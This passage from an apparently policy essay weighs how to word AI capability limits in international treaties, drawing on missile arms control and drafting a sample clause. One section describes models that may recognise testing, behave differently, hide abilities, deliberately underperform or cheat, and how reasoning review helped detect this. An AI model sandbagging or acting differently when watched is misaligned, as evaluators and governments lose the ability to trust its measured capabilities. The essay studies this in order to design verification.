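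- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not crossed it.
- Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that the threshold did appear to have been passed. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the unredacted report.
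- On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Both statements could be true, because the policy covers expected progress as well as observed progress.

As with the SS-25, the difficulty was measurement; nobody disputed what "double" meant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated the speed-up at about 2, but that it could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3. In the policy's example, a speed-up of 1.3 would produce a 17-fold annual gain, and a speed-up of 3 would produce a 729-fold gain.

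The baseline was also harder to establish than the weight of an old missile. It includes the progress Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI, which nobody can observe. Asking staff how much AI helps them is a poor substitute. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met a threshold, and it can change the threshold's wording. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). It later revised the research threshold. A company can reasonably revise a voluntary policy as it learns more, but a treaty would hardly bind governments if each could revise the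 terms on its own.

### Why a test score can mislead

A model's score depends heavily on how testers use it. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that the best results on MMLU-Pro mostly came from elaborate methods, such as showing the model 32 worked examples and taking the best of eight attempts. They would instead give every model the questions without examples. That method is fair for comparing models, but a treaty about danger also has to account for what a determined user could get a model to do.

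More computing time can turn a rare success into a reliable one. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a model with a 5 percent chance, the figures are:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent |
| 10 | 40 percent |
| 50 | 92 percent |
| 100 | 99 percent |

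If a user can recognise the right answer, a limit on what a model "can" do means little unless the agreement also specifies a budget. Recognising the right answer is easy when it is a working computer program and hard when it is a new theory. MIRI's draft definition of the methods used to create advanced models excludes prompting because it does not change the model's parameters.

A developer may also want a low score, and could train the model to do badly on a particular benchmark or test it with poor instructions. START I's negotiators faced a similar problem with missiles tested under a light load. They dealt with it by calculating how much each missile could theoretically carry, but no comparable calculation exists for AI.

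Unlike a missile, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that this awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that its models may have stronger hidden abilities. Testers can partly check for this. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system's review of the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident in the results. Such checks need the developer's cooperation, and METR expected them to require considerable work as models improved.

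Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausible that by May 2025 HumanEval, one of the four benchmarks in their example, could no longer distinguish between the leading models. They thought MMLU-Pro might soon have the same problem.

Once several models score close to 100 percent on a benchmark, it can no longer show which is better. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark when the best three models come within a percentage point of the maximum. The more serious problem for a treaty is that a 50 percent threshold might be sensible when negotiators choose it, but every leading model might already exceed it when the treaty takes effect.

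### Four ways to draft a limit

Negotiators could write a capability limit in several ways, each with a counterpart in the missile treaties:

| Form | Main strength | Main weakness | Closest treaty term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named test with a maximum score | Both sides can repeat the measurement | Developers can stop just below the limit, and the test becomes outdated | The 5 km/s limit on test targets in the 1997 agreements |
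| A general standard applied by a commission | It can cover abilities that nobody foresaw | The commission may be unable to agree | "Tested in an ABM mode" |
| A presumption based on compute, which the developer can rebut | It applies before anyone can test the model | It misses capable models that needed little compute | START I's rule for bombers larger than 310 square metres |
| A list of named models | Nobody has to measure anything | It omits future models and may omit modified copies | SALT II's list of heavy bombers |

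General standards work better inside the EU than they would between rivals, because the Commission can designate a model without the developer's agreement. It does so after weighing several criteria, including the model's training data, compute and benchmark results (Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*). An international council of experts would have less authority. Finke warns that governments might weigh the risks differently from the council, for example by caring more about unemployment than about AI escaping control, and might then see its rulings as a threat to their sovereignty.

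Of these forms, only the presumption gives early warning of a new model. In the EU, a developer may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Between rival governments, the presumption would be hard to rebut, because the developer would have to reveal evidence about its model to a competitor.

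A list could still help set a baseline. SALT II defined a heavy ICBM by comparison with the SS-19, which only the Soviet Union could weigh. Negotiators of an AI agreement could choose a model that anyone can download as their reference, so that both sides could test it themselves.

Governments could also ban models by intended use, as they did with blinding lasers. Lamberth and Scharre report that this ban has succeeded so far, although it covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people and doesn't limit a laser's power. A similar ban would cover few general-purpose models, because their developers don't design them to make weapons, though the models may develop that ability anyway.

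### From a vague clause to a usable one

A presumption and a test can make up for some of each other's weaknesses if compute determines which models need testing and the test determines what happens to them. Suppose a first draft reads: "No party shall permit the use of an AI model that can replace skilled AI researchers." This leaves open who counts as skilled, how often the model must succeed, what it may cost and who checks. A more usable version, with invented figures, might contain these rules:

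1. **Coverage.** The clause applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and to any other model that a party nominates with reasons. The developer may not release the model or use it for research until testing is complete.
2. **Test.** A joint technical body gives the model 200 unpublished research tasks, each of which would take an experienced engineer about a day. The limit is a score of 50 percent, averaged over three runs.
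3. **Conditions.** The model has a command line, a Python tool and a code editor. On each task it may use computation costing up to five times the engineer's pay.
4. **Elicitation.** The developer and a team from each party have 30 days to find the best method. They may train the model further, using up to 1 percent of its original training compute, but not on the test tasks. They test a version without the safeguards that make it refuse requests.
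5. **Access.** The teams work at the developer's site, where they can read the model's reasoning and the relevant training records but cannot copy the model. The developer also answers a written checklist.
6. **Conflicting results.** The highest score that another team can reproduce counts. If it falls between 43 and 57 percent, the body adds 200 new tasks, and a combined score of 45 percent or more puts the model over the limit. Evidence of deliberate underperformance does the same unless the developer can explain it.
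7. **Revision.** The body replaces the tasks every six months. It tests the same reference model on the old and new sets to check that they are equally hard.

Much of this has precedents. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend three runs for most of their question-and-answer tests and a similar set of tools for tests of practical work. They would also let a regulator's result override the developer's if the regulator got a much better score with the same methods. Counting the highest score follows START I, which generally used a missile's highest throw-weight from any test.

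The margins in rule 6 depend on the number of tasks. If a model would succeed on half of all such tasks, its score on a random sample of 200 will usually fall within about 7 percentage points of 50%. With 400 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 5 points. A margin that makes a model above the limit unlikely to pass will also cause some models slightly below the limit to fail.

Two honest teams would probably get similar results under these rules. They might still disagree about whether 50 percent was the right limit, since a model that can finish a day's work may be poor at planning a year of research. Negotiators would have to settle the limit by bargaining, as US and Soviet negotiators would have had to do with a limit of 70 cubic metres for a light missile.

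Governments would probably object most to the rule on access. METR, an American non-profit, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Under a treaty, the inspectors might come from a country where those developers work. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) suggests designing inspections to reveal whether a party is complying and as little else as possible, but considers it unproven that this would work against a hostile state.

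### Whether wording matters

A sceptic could reply that careful drafting does not matter if governments cannot verify an agreement or do not want one. Daley gives an example from 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty the two governments signed that year left out underground tests.

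Lamberth and Scharre likewise find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. They think governments show restraint mainly because they fear others will respond in kind, and that it matters little whether an agreement is legally binding. This is a serious objection because advanced AI is very valuable. A government that thought a model would bring a decisive advantage would not give it up because of a well-written clause.

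But verification depends on wording, because inspectors need to know what they are looking for. Lamberth and Scharre themselves count clarity among the conditions for successful arms control. Several of Daley's questions about verification are partly questions of definition, such as how to add up a training run divided among several sites. Agreed margins of error can also help answer an agreement's political opponents, who, Daley warns, can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. That argument would be harder to make if the parties had already decided how much doubt they would accept.

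Governments can also work on definitions before they are ready to accept limits. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, states agreed to work towards a shared understanding of risk thresholds, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast to spend two decades on this, but American and Chinese researchers could start by testing the same downloadable model on the same tasks and finding out why their scores differ.
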